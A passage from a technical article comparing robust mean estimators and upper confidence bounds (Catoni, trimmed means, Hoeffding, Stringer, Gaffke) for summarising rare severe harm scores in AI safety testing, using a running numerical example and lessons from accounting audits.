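If σ is too large, the guarantee still holds, but the margin is wider than necessary and the estimate moves towards the sample mean. If σ is too small, the estimator shrinks the severe failures heavily and the margin is narrow. With σ = 1, the interval runs from 0.08 to 0.19, so its upper end is less than a fifth of the true mean harm.

The value 0.14 is the standard deviation of a sample with 48 mild failures and no severe ones. A tester who takes σ from such a sample will report 0.02 ± 0.008, and using the same σ to analyse the next test will shrink any severe failures in it to almost nothing. One severe failure in the sample raises the calculated σ to 20.4, and two raise it to 28.9. The sample therefore gives a reasonable σ only when it already contains severe failures.

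If σ is correct, however, even a sample without severe failures gives an interval that extends up to 1.78 and includes the true mean harm. The sample mean's interval also includes it when testers know σ.

### Where a variance limit can come from

The theorem still holds if the tester replaces σ² with any upper limit on it. When harm scores have a maximum B, such a limit follows from simple algebra. A score X between 0 and B satisfies X² ≤ BX, so the mean of X² is at most Bμ, and

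σ² ≤ μ(B − μ)

In the running example, this bound gives 1,019, close to the true variance of 999, but it depends on μ, which the test is meant to estimate. A tester who knows nothing about μ must assume the worst case, μ = B/2, which gives σ ≤ 500 and the useless margin in the last row of the table.

A rough limit on the mean helps considerably. Suppose monitoring of an earlier version of the model, together with evidence that the new version is no worse, shows that mean harm is at most 10. Then σ is at most 99.5, and the interval's upper end is about 6.3. The test has lowered the limit on mean harm from 10 to 6.3. If the tester instead assumes from the start that mean harm is at most 3, the upper end is about 3.8, and the test adds nothing to the assumption. (Other upper bounds need only the maximum score.)

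Lepski's method is meant to avoid the need for a variance limit. The tester lists many possible values of σ and computes an interval for each, using a smaller δ to account for the number of intervals. For each σ, the tester then finds the range shared by its interval and the intervals for all larger σ. The estimate is the midpoint of the smallest such range. Catoni proves that this roughly doubles the error bound, in addition to the increase from the smaller δ. The tester can't calculate the bound because it still depends on the true σ, which is unknown.

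For harm scores, the method can give almost the same estimate as discarding the severe failures. Suppose the list of σ values runs from 0.01 to 100 times the true σ, in steps of 5%. With the two severe failures in the sample, the intervals for small σ still overlap all those for larger σ, so the method selects the smallest σ in the list and returns an estimate of about 0.05. This is within the theorem's error bound of about 5.8.

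Catoni also shows how to estimate the variance itself if the tester knows an upper limit on the *kurtosis*, which is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by σ⁴. In the running example the kurtosis is about 998, and the method's conditions require about 137,000 outputs at δ = 0.05. When severe failures all have the same score and dominate the total harm, the kurtosis is about one divided by their rate. Assuming a kurtosis limit of 1,000 therefore means assuming that the rate of severe failures is at least about one in a thousand, which few testers could justify.

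### An estimator that needs no variance

In *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in ℝ*, Lee and Valiant (2020) achieve the constant √2 for every distribution with a finite variance, without knowing the variance. Their estimator starts from a median-of-means estimate, κ, then replaces a fraction of each score with κ and averages the results. The fraction is proportional to the score's squared distance from κ, capped at 1, and the fractions for all the scores must add up to ⅓ log(1/δ).

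The amount ⅓ log(1/δ) comes from counts of rare events. If a test finds k severe failures, k is the natural estimate of the expected number. But such counts are skewed, so they land far above the expected number more often than far below it. Lee and Valiant calculate that subtracting ⅓ log(1/δ) from k balances the largest likely overestimate and underestimate.

For δ = 0.05, this amount is almost exactly 1. In the sample with two severe failures, the estimator discards about half of each, and the estimate is about 0.44. It would be about 0.85 with three severe failures and about 0.02 with one. In effect, the tester reports the sample mean with one severe failure removed. For δ = 0.0001, the amount is about 3, which removes both severe failures and reduces the estimate to 0.02. Catoni's estimate also depends on δ, but with the true σ, the same change in δ lowers it only from 0.71 to 0.62.

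The margin of Lee and Valiant's estimator still contains the unknown σ, as it does for median-of-means. Its constant approaches √2 only when δ is very small and the sample size is much larger than log(1/δ), whereas Catoni's bound is explicit for any sample above the minimum size.

A cleverer choice of ψ would not help much either. van Parys and Zwart (2026), in *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis*, treat the choice as an optimisation problem. For a known variance limit σ², they construct an estimator whose probability of being too high by more than Δ is at most

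exp(−(n/2) log(1 + Δ²/σ²))

and the same bound applies to being too low. They prove that no estimator of any kind can make the worst-case probability fall at a faster exponential rate as n grows. In the running example, their bound reduces the margin from 1.755 to 1.754.

However, the worst case in the proof is a distribution with two values, about 31.7 and −31.7 in the running example, that occur almost equally often. Harm scores from a safety test, by contrast, are never negative and are mostly zero. A method that uses those facts could still do better than one that uses only the variance.

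### Tests that people watch as they run

Catoni's interval is valid for a sample size fixed in advance. A tester who recomputes it after every output and stops when the result looks good has many chances to stop when the interval misses μ. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (Wang and Ramdas, 2022) solves this with a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that all contain μ simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, so the tester can stop at any time and for any reason.

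After t outputs, the interval consists of every value m for which

|Σ ψ(λᵢ(Xᵢ − m))| ≤ (σ²/2) Σ λᵢ² + log(2/δ)

Here λᵢ does the job of α, but the tester sets it separately for each output, before seeing the score, and lowers it as the test goes on. The proof follows a running product, which multiplies together

exp(ψ(λᵢ(Xᵢ − μ)) − λᵢ²σ²/2)

for each output so far. The expected value of this product never exceeds 1. Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's inequality to a whole sequence, then limits the probability that the product ever reaches 2/δ to δ/2.

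Wang and Ramdas simulated 800 observations from a heavy-tailed distribution and checked the intervals after each one. With Catoni's ordinary interval, the share of runs in which the interval had missed the true mean at least once soon passed 5%, while the confidence sequence stayed within that limit. A cruder approach is to use Catoni's ordinary interval with a smaller δ at every step. In one comparison, this approach needed 880 observations to show that a mean was above zero, while the confidence sequence needed 246.

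The extra protection makes the interval wider. With the true σ, the recommended settings give a margin of about 2.8 after 2,400 outputs of the running example, compared with 1.76 for a single planned analysis. The order of the outputs also affects the interval, because λᵢ falls over time. A severe failure in the first few dozen outputs raises the centre of the final interval by about 0.6, while one near the end raises it by about 0.2. Testers should therefore shuffle the prompts before testing.

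A confidence sequence also needs a limit on the variance that is known from a source other than the test. Wang and Ramdas cite a 1956 theorem by Bahadur and Savage, which implies that no statistical test can do better than chance even at telling whether a mean is zero without a known limit on the variance or a similar quantity. They extend their method to distributions with infinite variance, as does *Catoni-style Confidence Sequences under Infinite Variance* (2022), but these extensions require a limit on a lower moment instead. Scores with a maximum don't need these extensions.

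*Nonasymptotic Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation in Smooth Banach Spaces* (Whitehouse, Chugg and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler method whose bounds also hold at all sample sizes. The tester makes a rough estimate from the first few outputs, limits how far each later score can lie from it, and averages the results. The average is easy to update after each output, but the method also needs a known limit on the variance, and its proven margin is larger. With the true σ and 2,400 outputs, the margin is at least 4.1 even if the rough estimate is perfect.

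### When a variance limit is good enough

Catoni's estimator is a defensible summary of harm scores when testers can justify a variance limit before they see the results. The most practical way to justify one is to score harm on a scale with a fixed maximum and take a limit on mean harm from a much larger body of evidence, such as monitoring of a similar model in use. That evidence has to cover the same kind of prompts, because severe failures may be far more common in a test full of jailbreaks than in ordinary traffic.

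The test should also be large enough for severe scores to count almost in full. With the function ψ used here, a score of B counts for at least 95% of its value when αB is at most about 0.7. In the running example with the true σ, this requires about 15,000 outputs, of which 15 are expected to be severe failures. In smaller tests, publishing the sample mean next to Catoni's estimate lets readers see how much the estimator has lowered the measured harm.

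Catoni's estimator is most useful when many estimates must all be right at once, as on a leaderboard, because its margin grows much more slowly than Chebyshev's margin for the sample mean as δ shrinks. For a single result at δ = 0.05, Catoni's margin is 1.76 and Chebyshev's is 2.9, so the variance limit matters more than the choice of estimator.

Results can sometimes show that the limit was too low. Suppose a tester assumes that severe failures occur at most once in 10,000 outputs and then finds two in 2,400. Under that assumption, the chance of finding two or more is at most about 2.5%, so the tester should doubt the limit. But a test that finds no severe failures can't show that the limit is too low. At the true rate of one in 1,000, 9% of tests would find none, and the tester would then report a mean harm of 0.02 with a margin of about 0.6.

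## Trimmed means, and the robust estimators compared

A *trimmed mean* drops the k largest and the k smallest scores and averages the rest. A *winsorized mean* replaces the k scores at each end with the nearest remaining score, then averages all the scores. People usually state k as a percentage of the sample, so a 1% trimmed mean of 2,400 scores drops 24 from the top and 24 from the bottom.

In the sample with 48 mild and 2 severe failures, the top 24 scores are the 2 severe failures and 22 of the mild ones. The 1% trimmed mean is therefore 26 / 2,352, or about 0.011. The 1% winsorized mean counts each severe failure as 1, the 25th largest score, and comes to 50 / 2,400, or about 0.021. The true mean harm is 1.02.

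AI evaluations often trim far more than 1%. *Promptception* (2025) drops 10% of the scores from each end when it compares models across differently worded prompts. For comparisons over many tasks, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the interquartile mean, which drops a quarter from each end. Both means would be 0 for the running example, because only 50 of the 2,400 scores are above 0.

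### What the theorems guarantee

Lugosi and Mendelson analyse a version that splits the sample into two halves of n scores each. The first half sets the cut-offs, and the second half supplies the average. The fraction to cut at each end (here called ε, which earlier stood for contamination) is

ε = 16 log(8/δ) / (3n)

The tester finds the scores in the first half that mark off the lowest and highest fraction ε, then pulls any score in the second half that lies outside those limits in to the nearer one. With probability at least 1 − δ,

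|μ̂ − μ| ≤ 9σ√(log(8/δ)/n)

Splitting the sample makes the cut-offs independent of the scores in the average. Those scores are then independent and bounded, so Bernstein's inequality limits how far their average can be from its expected value. The rest of the proof shows that the cut-offs shift this expected value by at most a multiple of σ√ε.

In the running example, n is 1,200, and δ = 0.05 makes ε about 2.3%, or 27 scores at each end. The upper cut-off is above 0 only if at least 28 of the 50 failures land in the first half. In about three quarters of random splits, fewer than 28 do, and the estimate is exactly 0. In the other splits the estimate is at most 0.018, and the guaranteed margin is 18.5.

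Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025), in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, prove a similar guarantee for the ordinary trimmed mean, without splitting the sample. They set k to log(4/δ), rounded up, and write x for √(2 log(4/δ)). With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is then at most

(3√2 + 8 + (4 + 4√2)x) σ/√n

The proof uses the fact that, given the cut-off scores, the scores between them behave like independent draws from a bounded distribution. For δ = 0.05, k is 5 whatever the sample size. The estimate for the running example is 45 / 2,390, or about 0.019. The formula gives a margin of 26.3, but a more general theorem in the same paper gives 8.9 for a sample of this size.

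Under extra conditions, the margin shrinks to nearly the best possible. In the running example, those conditions require about 340,000 outputs, even in their loosest form and with the distribution known. A tester who relied on the paper's explicit moment condition would need about five trillion outputs. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that the constants are too large for practical use.

They also show how to compute a confidence interval from the trimmed scores alone, using the standard deviation of those scores in place of the unknown σ. This would remove the main obstacle to using Catoni's estimator. But with five scores trimmed at each end, the 95% interval for the running example is 0.013 to 0.024, and the true mean harm is more than 40 times the upper end. The example is far from meeting the theorem's conditions, so this result doesn't contradict the theorem. However, those conditions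 depend on how heavy the tail is, which a tester can't judge after removing the extreme scores.

### Why the estimate is too low

Suppose a tester trims a fraction t at each end, and at least that fraction of outputs scores 0. Trimming the bottom then removes no harm at all. Trimming the top removes t × T(t), where T(t) is the tail average over the worst fraction t. As the sample grows, the trimmed mean approaches

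(μ − t × T(t)) / (1 − 2t)

With t = 0.01 and T(t) = 100.9, this is (1.02 − 1.009) / 0.98, or 0.011. Dividing by 1 − 2t raises the result a little, because the tester has also thrown away some zeros. The result is still below μ whenever T(t) is more than twice μ, which is always true when more than half of all outputs score 0.

The winsorized mean approaches μ − E[max(X − c, 0)], where c is the upper cut-off. This limit cannot exceed μ if the lower cut-off is 0. Here c is 1 and the expected excess is 0.999, so the limit is 0.021.

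Trimming both ends of a symmetric distribution leaves its mean unchanged because the losses cancel, but harm scores have no low extremes to offset the high ones, so trimming lowers their mean. A larger test with the same trimming percentage doesn't remove this bias. *Improved subsample-and-aggregate via the private modified winsorized mean* (2025) proves this for the exponential distribution, where a 10% trimmed mean converges to about 0.83 when the true mean is 1. *Heavy Tail Robust Estimation and Inference for Average Treatment Effects* (2024) reports that symmetric trimming of an asymmetric distribution also biases estimates of treatment effects, even in the limit.

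Trimming a fixed number of scores is better. With k = 5, a test of 24,000 outputs that finds the expected 24 severe failures gives an estimate of 0.81, and a test ten times larger gives 1.00. The estimator drops 5 severe failures however many the test finds, so keeping the loss below 10% requires finding about 50, which takes about 50,000 outputs. Median-of-means needed about 166,000 outputs for the same accuracy.

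Choosing k from the data is an old idea, but according to Oliveira and colleagues, the theory behind it assumes a distribution symmetric around its median. Their simulations also use only symmetric distributions. The sample mean was erratic for the heaviest tails, while Catoni's estimator and a trimmed mean with k = 6 stayed close to the true value. Symmetric data cannot reveal a one-sided bias, so these results don't show how the trimmed mean would perform on harm scores.

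### What resistance to false scores costs

The trimmed mean's main advantage is its resistance to false scores. Suppose an adversary sees all the scores and replaces up to a known fraction of them with any values. Oliveira and colleagues trim that maximum number of scores at each end, plus log(4/δ) more, rounded up. They prove that the error is within a constant factor of the best that any estimator can achieve.

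The judge described earlier wrongly flags 0.5% of outputs, or about 12 in 2,400, so k is 12 + 5 = 17. If all 12 false flags score 1,000, the sample mean rises to about 5.9. The trimmed mean drops the 12 false flags, the 2 real severe failures and 3 mild ones, and gives 0.019, about one fiftieth of the true value. This error is within the theorem's bound, because the term for replaced scores is about 1.6 even before it is multiplied by a constant, which is more than the mean harm itself.

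Trimming can't recover failures that the judge missed. These errors depend on the scores they replace, and *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (2025) describes such errors as more harmful than random ones. If the judge scores both severe failures as 0, it changes fewer than 0.1% of the scores but removes 98% of the measured harm.

### Mean, trimmed mean and median side by side

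A forecasting study shows what each summary leaves out. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, tested language models on quantities that grow quickly and then stop growing. In one experiment they used two sizes of Llama 3.1, with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, each before and after post-training, which turns a raw model into an assistant. Each model saw the first 60 days of 100 simulated epidemics and forecast the daily infections that followed. The error score compares the range of forecasts with the actual outcome and has no upper limit. These are the errors 210 days ahead:

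| Model | Mean | 10% trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, before post-training | 26,000 | 3,100 | 190 |
| 70B, after | 1.3 × 10²² | 1.1 million | 230 |
| 405B, before post-training | 5.2 × 10¹⁹ | 67,000 | 680 |
| 405B, after | 3.9 × 10⁵⁴ | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ | 23,000 |

A few absurd forecasts produced the largest means, which have no physical meaning because the simulated populations had at most a million people. The median, by contrast, can change too little when many errors grow sharply. For the smaller model, it rose by only about a fifth after post-training, although the error grew at least tenfold on 41% of the epidemics. For the larger model, the error grew that much on 63% of them, and the median rose about 34-fold.

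Merrill and colleagues therefore used the trimmed mean as their main figure. Their significance tests compare the ranks of paired differences, so the choice of summary doesn't affect them. The trimmed mean worked well here because the failures were common enough that dropping the worst 10% of forecasts still left most of the 41% in the average. If post-training had ruined only 5% of the forecasts, the trimmed mean wouldn't have shown the damage either.

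Together, the mean, trimmed mean and median roughly indicate how common large errors are. A large increase in the mean alone suggests that they affect fewer than 10% of cases. If the trimmed mean also rises but the median hardly moves, the share is probably between 10% and 50%. If all three rise sharply, it is probably above half. In the running example, the mean is 0.85 and the other two are 0, which fits the first pattern. It is simpler to report the share of severe cases directly, as Merrill and colleagues did with their 41% and 63%.

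A maximum score would also have kept the mean usable. Infections in a population of a million can't exceed a million, so capping each forecast at the population size would have limited how far absurd forecasts could distort the mean. Unlike the cut-off in a winsorized mean, which depends on the sample, this cap depends on what the score measures.

### The case for stable rankings

The best argument for robust estimators is that one output should not change a leaderboard. A single severe failure or false flag moves the sample mean by 0.42. The trimmed mean with k = 5 stays near 0.02 in about 96% of tests of the running example, and a few false flags would rarely change that.

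Some evidence suggests that robust summaries can rank models better than the mean. *FLARE* (2026) evaluates embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, and combines many scores into one per model. The median gave the best rank correlation on 9 of 11 datasets. On two datasets of sentence pairs, the median reached a correlation of 0.83, while the mean reached at most 0.45 because a few pairs had anomalous scores. But a 10% trimmed mean did best on a dataset of scientific papers, where the extreme scores may have carried real information.

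Robust summaries might also be harder to manipulate. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many tasks a developer would have to train on to put a model at the top of a leaderboard, assuming training on a task produces a perfect score. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, the typical model needed 16 subjects if the leaderboard ranked by the mean and 23 if it ranked by the median. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks, it needed 13 tasks for the mean and 12 for the median, so the median had no advantage. The mean win rate was the hardest to manipulate on both benchmarks, but it ignores how badly a model loses.

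These studies combine scores across tasks or text pairs. A trimmed mean that combines harm scores across outputs is easier to game. In the running example, a developer who fixed both severe failures would lower the 1% trimmed mean only from 0.011 to 0.010. One who ignored them and fixed half the mild failures would lower it to 0.001, although the sample mean would fall only from 0.85 to 0.84. The ranking would be stable, but it would favor the developer who left the severe failures in place. Re-scoring the flagged outputs remains the better remedy for false flags.

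### All the estimators on one sample

This table applies each estimator to the 2,400 scores with 48 mild and 2 severe failures, at δ = 0.05. The margins use the true σ of 31.6. The last column shows how many severe failures the estimator can completely or almost completely ignore in a test of this size.

| Estimator | Estimate | Margin | Assumptions | Severe failures it can ignore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
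| Sample mean | 0.85 | 2.9 | Finite variance | 0 |
| Catoni | 0.71 | 1.76 | Known limit on the variance | 0 (counts each at 83%) |
| Lee and Valiant | 0.44 | 1.8, only in the limit | Finite variance | 1 |
| Median-of-means, 24 blocks | 0.02 | 6.3 | Finite variance | 11 |
| Trimmed mean, k = 5 | 0.019 | 8.9 | Finite variance | 5 |
| 1% trimmed mean | 0.011 | 18.4 | Finite variance | 24 |
| 1% winsorized mean | 0.021 | No theorem given here | None to compute it | 24 (counts each as a mild failure) |
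| Split-sample version | Usually 0 | 18.5 | Finite variance | 27 |

The estimates fall into two groups, depending on how many severe failures each estimator can ignore (last column). The sample contains two such failures, so every estimator that can ignore two or more gives about 0.02 or less. Every margin is larger than the true mean harm of 1.02, so none of these guarantees rules out an estimate of zero. Catoni's estimator is the best choice for a tester who can justify a limit on the variance. Without such a limit, the sample mean is the better summary, and the tester has to calculate its uncertainty from a bound that uses the maximum possible score.

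### Where robust estimators are suitable

Robust estimators work well when failures are frequent and their costs are noisy and have no natural maximum. Suppose an AI agent fails on a fifth of 2,400 tasks, and staff roughly estimate the cost of repairing each failure. Trimming the five highest scores removes about 1% of the 480 failures and protects the average from a mistyped cost. The tester can check whether trimming is safe by calculating the dropped scores' share of the total cost. In the running example, the top five scores contain 98% of the measured harm, so trimming is unsafe there.

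Trimmed means are also defensible when some scores are probably wrong and nobody can check them, for instance because the operator deleted the conversations for privacy and kept only the scores. The tester should then publish the trimmed mean and the sample mean together. If false flags are the only errors, the trimmed mean is probably too low and the sample mean too high. A large gap between them means the result depends on outputs nobody can read.

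Finally, some questions are about the typical output, such as which of two prompt wordings usually gets the better answer. *Promptception* uses its trimmed mean for this kind of comparison. A trimmed harm score can serve the same purpose if it is labeled "typical output", so that nobody uses it to estimate total harm. In the running example, multiplying the 1% trimmed mean by a million uses gives about 11,000 units of harm, while the expected total is 1.02 million.

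## Computing an upper confidence bound on mean harm

A sample mean below a safety limit is weak evidence that the model meets the limit. Suppose the limit is a mean harm of 1. The model in the running example has a mean harm of 1.02, slightly above the limit, but a developer who relied on the sample mean of 2,400 outputs would pass it 57% of the time. If the developer instead accepts a model only when an upper confidence bound on its mean harm is below the limit, a model that exceeds the limit passes at most a fraction δ of the time.

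An upper confidence bound on mean harm works only if it is valid. *Towards Automated Confidence Bound Provers and Searchers* (Phan and Learned-Miller, 2026) defines a bound as valid for a set of distributions if it holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every distribution in the set. Testers don't know their model's distribution, so the set should be as large as possible, though it can't include every distribution.

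### Why an upper bound needs a largest score

If harm scores can be arbitrarily large, no upper confidence bound on their mean is both valid and useful. The argument behind Bahadur and Savage's 1956 theorem proves this using only one very rare, very harmful output.

Let F be any distribution of harm scores, with mean μ. Let G be a second distribution that draws a score from F with probability 1 − ε and gives an enormous score M with probability ε. The mean of G is

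(1 − ε)μ + εM

If ε is one in ten million and M is ten billion, the rare output adds 1,000 to the mean. A test of 2,400 outputs has a 99.98% chance of missing it, and the scores then look exactly like scores from F.

Now let U be an upper bound that is valid for both distributions. It must be at least the mean of G in a fraction 1 − δ of tests of G. Since tests of F and G differ with probability at most nε, it follows that

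P(U ≥ (1 − ε)μ + εM) ≥ 1 − δ − nε

when the scores come from F. We can make ε as small as we like and still make εM as large as we like. So in at least 95% of tests of F, U must exceed every number. This is true even if F describes a model that never does any harm.

A lower bound doesn't have this problem, because scores can't be less than zero. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) covers lower bounds for nonnegative scores with no upper limit. For the sample with 48 mild and 2 severe failures, one such bound on mean harm is 0.17, whatever the largest possible score. For an upper bound, testers need outside information, such as a maximum score or the variance limit that Catoni's interval uses.

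### Where a maximum can come from

Election auditors have the same difficulty. They check a sample of ballot batches to see whether counting errors could have changed the winner, but a huge error in one unchecked batch could outweigh everything they found. *Risk-Limiting Audits by Stratified Union-Intersection Tests of Elections (SUITE)* (2018) relies on a maximum possible error for each batch, which is known before the audit from the batch's ballots and reported votes.

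Some AI harms have a known limit. If a payment agent can't spend more than $1,000 per task, $1,000 is a defensible maximum for the direct loss. Most harms have no such limit, so the maximum is the top of the judge's scale. The bound then applies to mean harm on that scale, where anything worse than the top level is counted as if it were at the top.

Raising the assumed maximum harm loosens the bound, but the bound is invalid if an output can do more harm than that maximum. Suppose testers assume a maximum of 1,000, but one output in 10,000 does harm worth 100,000. Including the usual mild failures, the true mean harm is 10.02. About 79% of tests with 2,400 outputs contain none of these catastrophes, and in those tests the best bounds described below would be about 1.27. If the judge's scale stops at 1,000, a catastrophe that does appear will look like an ordinary severe failure. Testers should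 state the maximum next to the bound and ask judges to mark outputs that seem to exceed it.

From here on, the maximum is B = 1,000 and δ is 0.05.

### Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein

Hoeffding's bound uses only the sample mean, the sample size and the maximum:

x̄ + B√(log(1/δ) / (2n))

For the running example, this is

0.85 + 1,000 × √(2.996 / 4,800) ≈ 25.8

The bound is so high because it must also hold for a model that scores 0 half the time and 1,000 the other half. That model has a variance of 250,000, compared with 999 in the running example. Hoeffding's formula does not account for how rare the observed failures are.

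The *empirical Bernstein* bound, which Maurer and Pontil published in 2009, uses the sample variance V:

x̄ + √(2V log(2/δ) / n) + 7B log(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

Here V is 833, and the three terms are 0.85, 1.60 and 3.59, for a total of 6.04. The last term covers the possibility that the sample variance is too low because the test missed some severe failures. It doesn't depend on the scores, so a test without severe failures still gives a bound of 3.62.

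That last term also makes the bound wide in small tests. *CleanScore* (2026), a method for auditing AI benchmarks, compares the two bounds on differences that lie between −1 and 1. With 50 items, the empirical Bernstein bound was wider than Hoeffding's for every type of data simulated. With 100 items, the last term of the empirical Bernstein bound was 0.207 by itself, while Hoeffding's whole margin was 0.272.

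### Counting the severe failures

A better approach for rare failures is to count them. If a test finds k severe failures in n outputs, the *Clopper–Pearson* upper limit u_k is the failure rate at which the chance of finding k or fewer is exactly δ. This calculation uses the binomial distribution, with no normal approximation. For k = 0, it requires (1 − u₀)ⁿ = δ, so

u₀ = 1 − δ^(1/n)

which is 0.125% for 2,400 outputs. For two severe failures, u₂ is 0.262%.

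To turn this into a bound on mean harm, testers can count every score above 1 as 1,000 and every score between 0 and 1 as 1. Mean harm is then at most 1,000 times the rate of severe failures plus the rate of mild ones. Testers need an upper limit on each rate, and the error probabilities of the two limits must add up to at most δ.

An even split of 0.025 each gives a bound of 3.007 + 0.026 = 3.03. The mild failures contribute so little that a looser limit on them adds almost nothing to the bound. Using 0.049 for the severe failures and 0.001 for the mild ones reduces it to 2.632 + 0.030 = 2.66. The testers have to choose the split before they see the results.

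This bound is less than half the empirical Bernstein bound, but it treats every score above 1 as the maximum, so a failure that scored 20 would count as 1,000.

### How auditors handled rare errors

Accountants met this problem in the 1950s. An auditor checks a sample of entries in a company's books to estimate how much the total is overstated. Nearly all the entries are correct, but a few may be badly wrong. *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing*, a 1988 report by a panel of the US National Academies, reviews the methods. In one study of 55 sets of customer accounts, the median share of wrong entries was 2.4%, so a sample of 100 would typically contain two or three. The researchers had chosen accounts with many errors, so a sample from ordinary books may well contain none.

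When a sample has no errors, the normal interval has no width, as if the auditor had proved the books perfect. The panel also reported simulations of samples with a few errors of varying size. These are the shares of tests in which the true error lay above the upper end of a 95% interval, where the correct share is 2.5%:

| Entries in the sample | 1% of entries wrong | 2% wrong | 8% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
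| 100 | 48.5% | 32.9% | 14.5% |
| 200 | 32.7% | 21.5% | 10.1% |
| 800 | 14.4% | 9.9% | 5.4% |

As in the running example, the expected number of errors matters more than the sample size. A sample of 100 entries with 8% wrong and a sample of 800 with 1% wrong both have eight expected errors, and the intervals fail about equally often for both.

In 1963, Kenneth Stringer of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells presented a solution he had developed with the Princeton statistician Frederick Stephan. It starts with *dollar-unit sampling*, in which the auditor draws individual dollars at random and checks the entry that contains each one. An entry of $1,000 is therefore 100 times as likely to come up as an entry of $10. For each dollar drawn, the auditor records the *taint*, the fraction of the entry that is overstated. Stringer assumed that no entry is overstated by more than its full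 recorded value, so the largest possible taint is 1.

For harm scores, the taint is the score divided by B. Sort the taints from largest to smallest as t₁, t₂, …, tₙ. The Stringer bound is

B × [u₀ + (u₁ − u₀)t₁ + (u₂ − u₁)t₂ + … + (uₙ − uₙ₋₁)tₙ]

where the u's are the Clopper–Pearson limits, and uₙ is 1. The first term is the allowance for failures that the test missed, and it assumes they all have the maximum score. Each failure in the sample then raises the bound in proportion to its own score. For the 2,400 outputs, the calculation is:

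| Part of the bound | Amount |
|---|---|
| Allowance with no failures seen, 1,000 × u₀ | 1.247 |
| First severe failure, 1,000 × (u₁ − u₀) | 0.728 |
| Second severe failure, 1,000 × (u₂ − u₁) | 0.646 |
| 48 mild failures, 1 × (u₅₀ − u₂) | 0.024 |
| Total | about 2.64 |

If the test had found no severe failures, the same formula would have given 1.27. Raising the maximum score B to 10,000 while keeping the same scores would make the first term ten times larger and increase the bound to 13.9.

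Auditors used the Stringer bound for decades without knowing why it worked. According to the panel, many simulations had found that it held at least as often as its stated confidence level requires, but nobody had proved this in general, and the auditing literature contained no intuitive explanation. The panel's main complaint was that the bound can be far too high. An auditor may then reject acceptable books, and the client pays for extra checks or unnecessary corrections.

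Pap and van Zuijlen (2000), in *Modified Stringer bounds*, summarise proofs that in large samples the bound is conservative at confidence levels of 50% or more and can fail at lower levels. Testers would only use levels of 50% or more, but these proofs don't guarantee that the bound holds for a test with two severe failures. For finite samples, the paper cites Bickel's 1992 guarantee that the bound holds with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ⁺¹, which is less than one in 10⁵³ for 2,400 outputs.

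Pap and van Zuijlen also discuss a variant that has a full proof. It replaces each taint t with 1 with probability t and with 0 otherwise, then applies the Clopper–Pearson limit to the number of ones. This makes the data pass/fail and keeps the average taint the same in expectation. In the running example, the two severe failures always count, and each mild one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of counting as severe. The bound is 2.62 in about 95% of draws and usually 3.23 in the rest. The drawback is that a tester who dislikes the result can draw again.

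Auditors also looked for tighter bounds. A bound based on the multinomial distribution was considerably tighter than Stringer's when the sample contained errors, but its true confidence level was unknown and the calculations became unmanageable beyond about ten errors. Bayesian bounds could also be tighter, but the annotated *Bibliography of Statistical Practice in Auditing* from the same panel notes that one of the best-known was sensitive to the auditor's prior assumptions.

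More recent methods still have problems when a sample contains very few errors. Helmers (2000), in *Inference on rare errors using asymptotic expansions and bootstrap calibration*, corrects the normal interval for skewness and then adjusts it with the bootstrap, but warns against using the method on samples of about 100 with no errors or only one. Berger, Chiodini and Zenga, in *Bounds for monetary-unit sampling in auditing*, propose a bound that was usually lower than Stringer's in their simulations, but they can't compute it when the sample has no errors, which is the case Stringer set out to solve.

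### Bounds with a proof for small samples

Anderson's bound, from 1969, is proven to hold at every sample size. It uses a limit on how far the observed distribution of scores could plausibly be from the true one, which the standard formula puts at 2.5 percentage points for 2,400 outputs. The bound is the mean score after the lowest 2.5% of scores are raised to the maximum. It can be much tighter than Hoeffding's bound when the lowest scores are well above zero. In the running example they are all zero, so both bounds are 25.8.

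In 2021 Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller proved a family of bounds for small samples, one of which is never higher than Anderson's. Phan and Learned-Miller explained the underlying idea in a later paper. To compute an upper bound, one ranks all possible test results from best to worst, then finds the largest mean harm for which a result at least as good as the observed one still has a probability above δ. This bound is valid for any ranking chosen in advance, and no valid bound that respects the same ranking can be lower. Computing it requires a search over all possible distributions, which is slow and usually requires approximations.

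The most useful bound for harm scores comes from a 2005 conjecture by Norbert Gaffke. To compute it:

1. add one imaginary output with the maximum score to the sample
2. give all n + 1 outputs random weights that add up to 1, by drawing an exponential random number for each and dividing by the total
3. calculate the weighted average of the scores
4. repeat many times and take the 95% quantile of the averages

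In the running example, the sample now has three severe failures, two real and one added. The 95% quantile of their combined weight is 0.262%, which equals the Clopper–Pearson limit for the two real failures. The three severe failures contribute 2.62 to the bound and the mild failures add about 0.02, for a total of 2.64. If there were no real severe failures, the bound would be 1.27.

These figures match Stringer's because the severe failures all have the maximum score. When some scores lie between zero and the maximum, Gaffke's bound can be noticeably lower than Stringer's. If the two severe failures had scored 500 each, Gaffke's bound would be 1.83 and Stringer's would be 1.96.

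For two decades, people who used Gaffke's bound had to rely on simulations, as auditors did with Stringer's bound. In July 2026, Vlassis and Thomas proved the bound valid for independent scores at every sample size in *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables*. Phan and Learned-Miller's paper, published five days later, still describes Gaffke's bound as unproven.

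Abraham (2026), in *Exact, narrow and fast*, compares the resulting two-sided interval with eight others on scores of 0, ½ and 1. These are the results for 30 observations and a nominal coverage of 95%:

| Interval | Lowest coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Gaffke | 95.4% | 0.27 |
| Betting | 94.6% | 0.32 |
| Anderson | 99.1% | 0.43 |
| Hoeffding | 99.1% | 0.47 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 100% | 0.85 |
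| Student's t | 31.4% | 0.25 |

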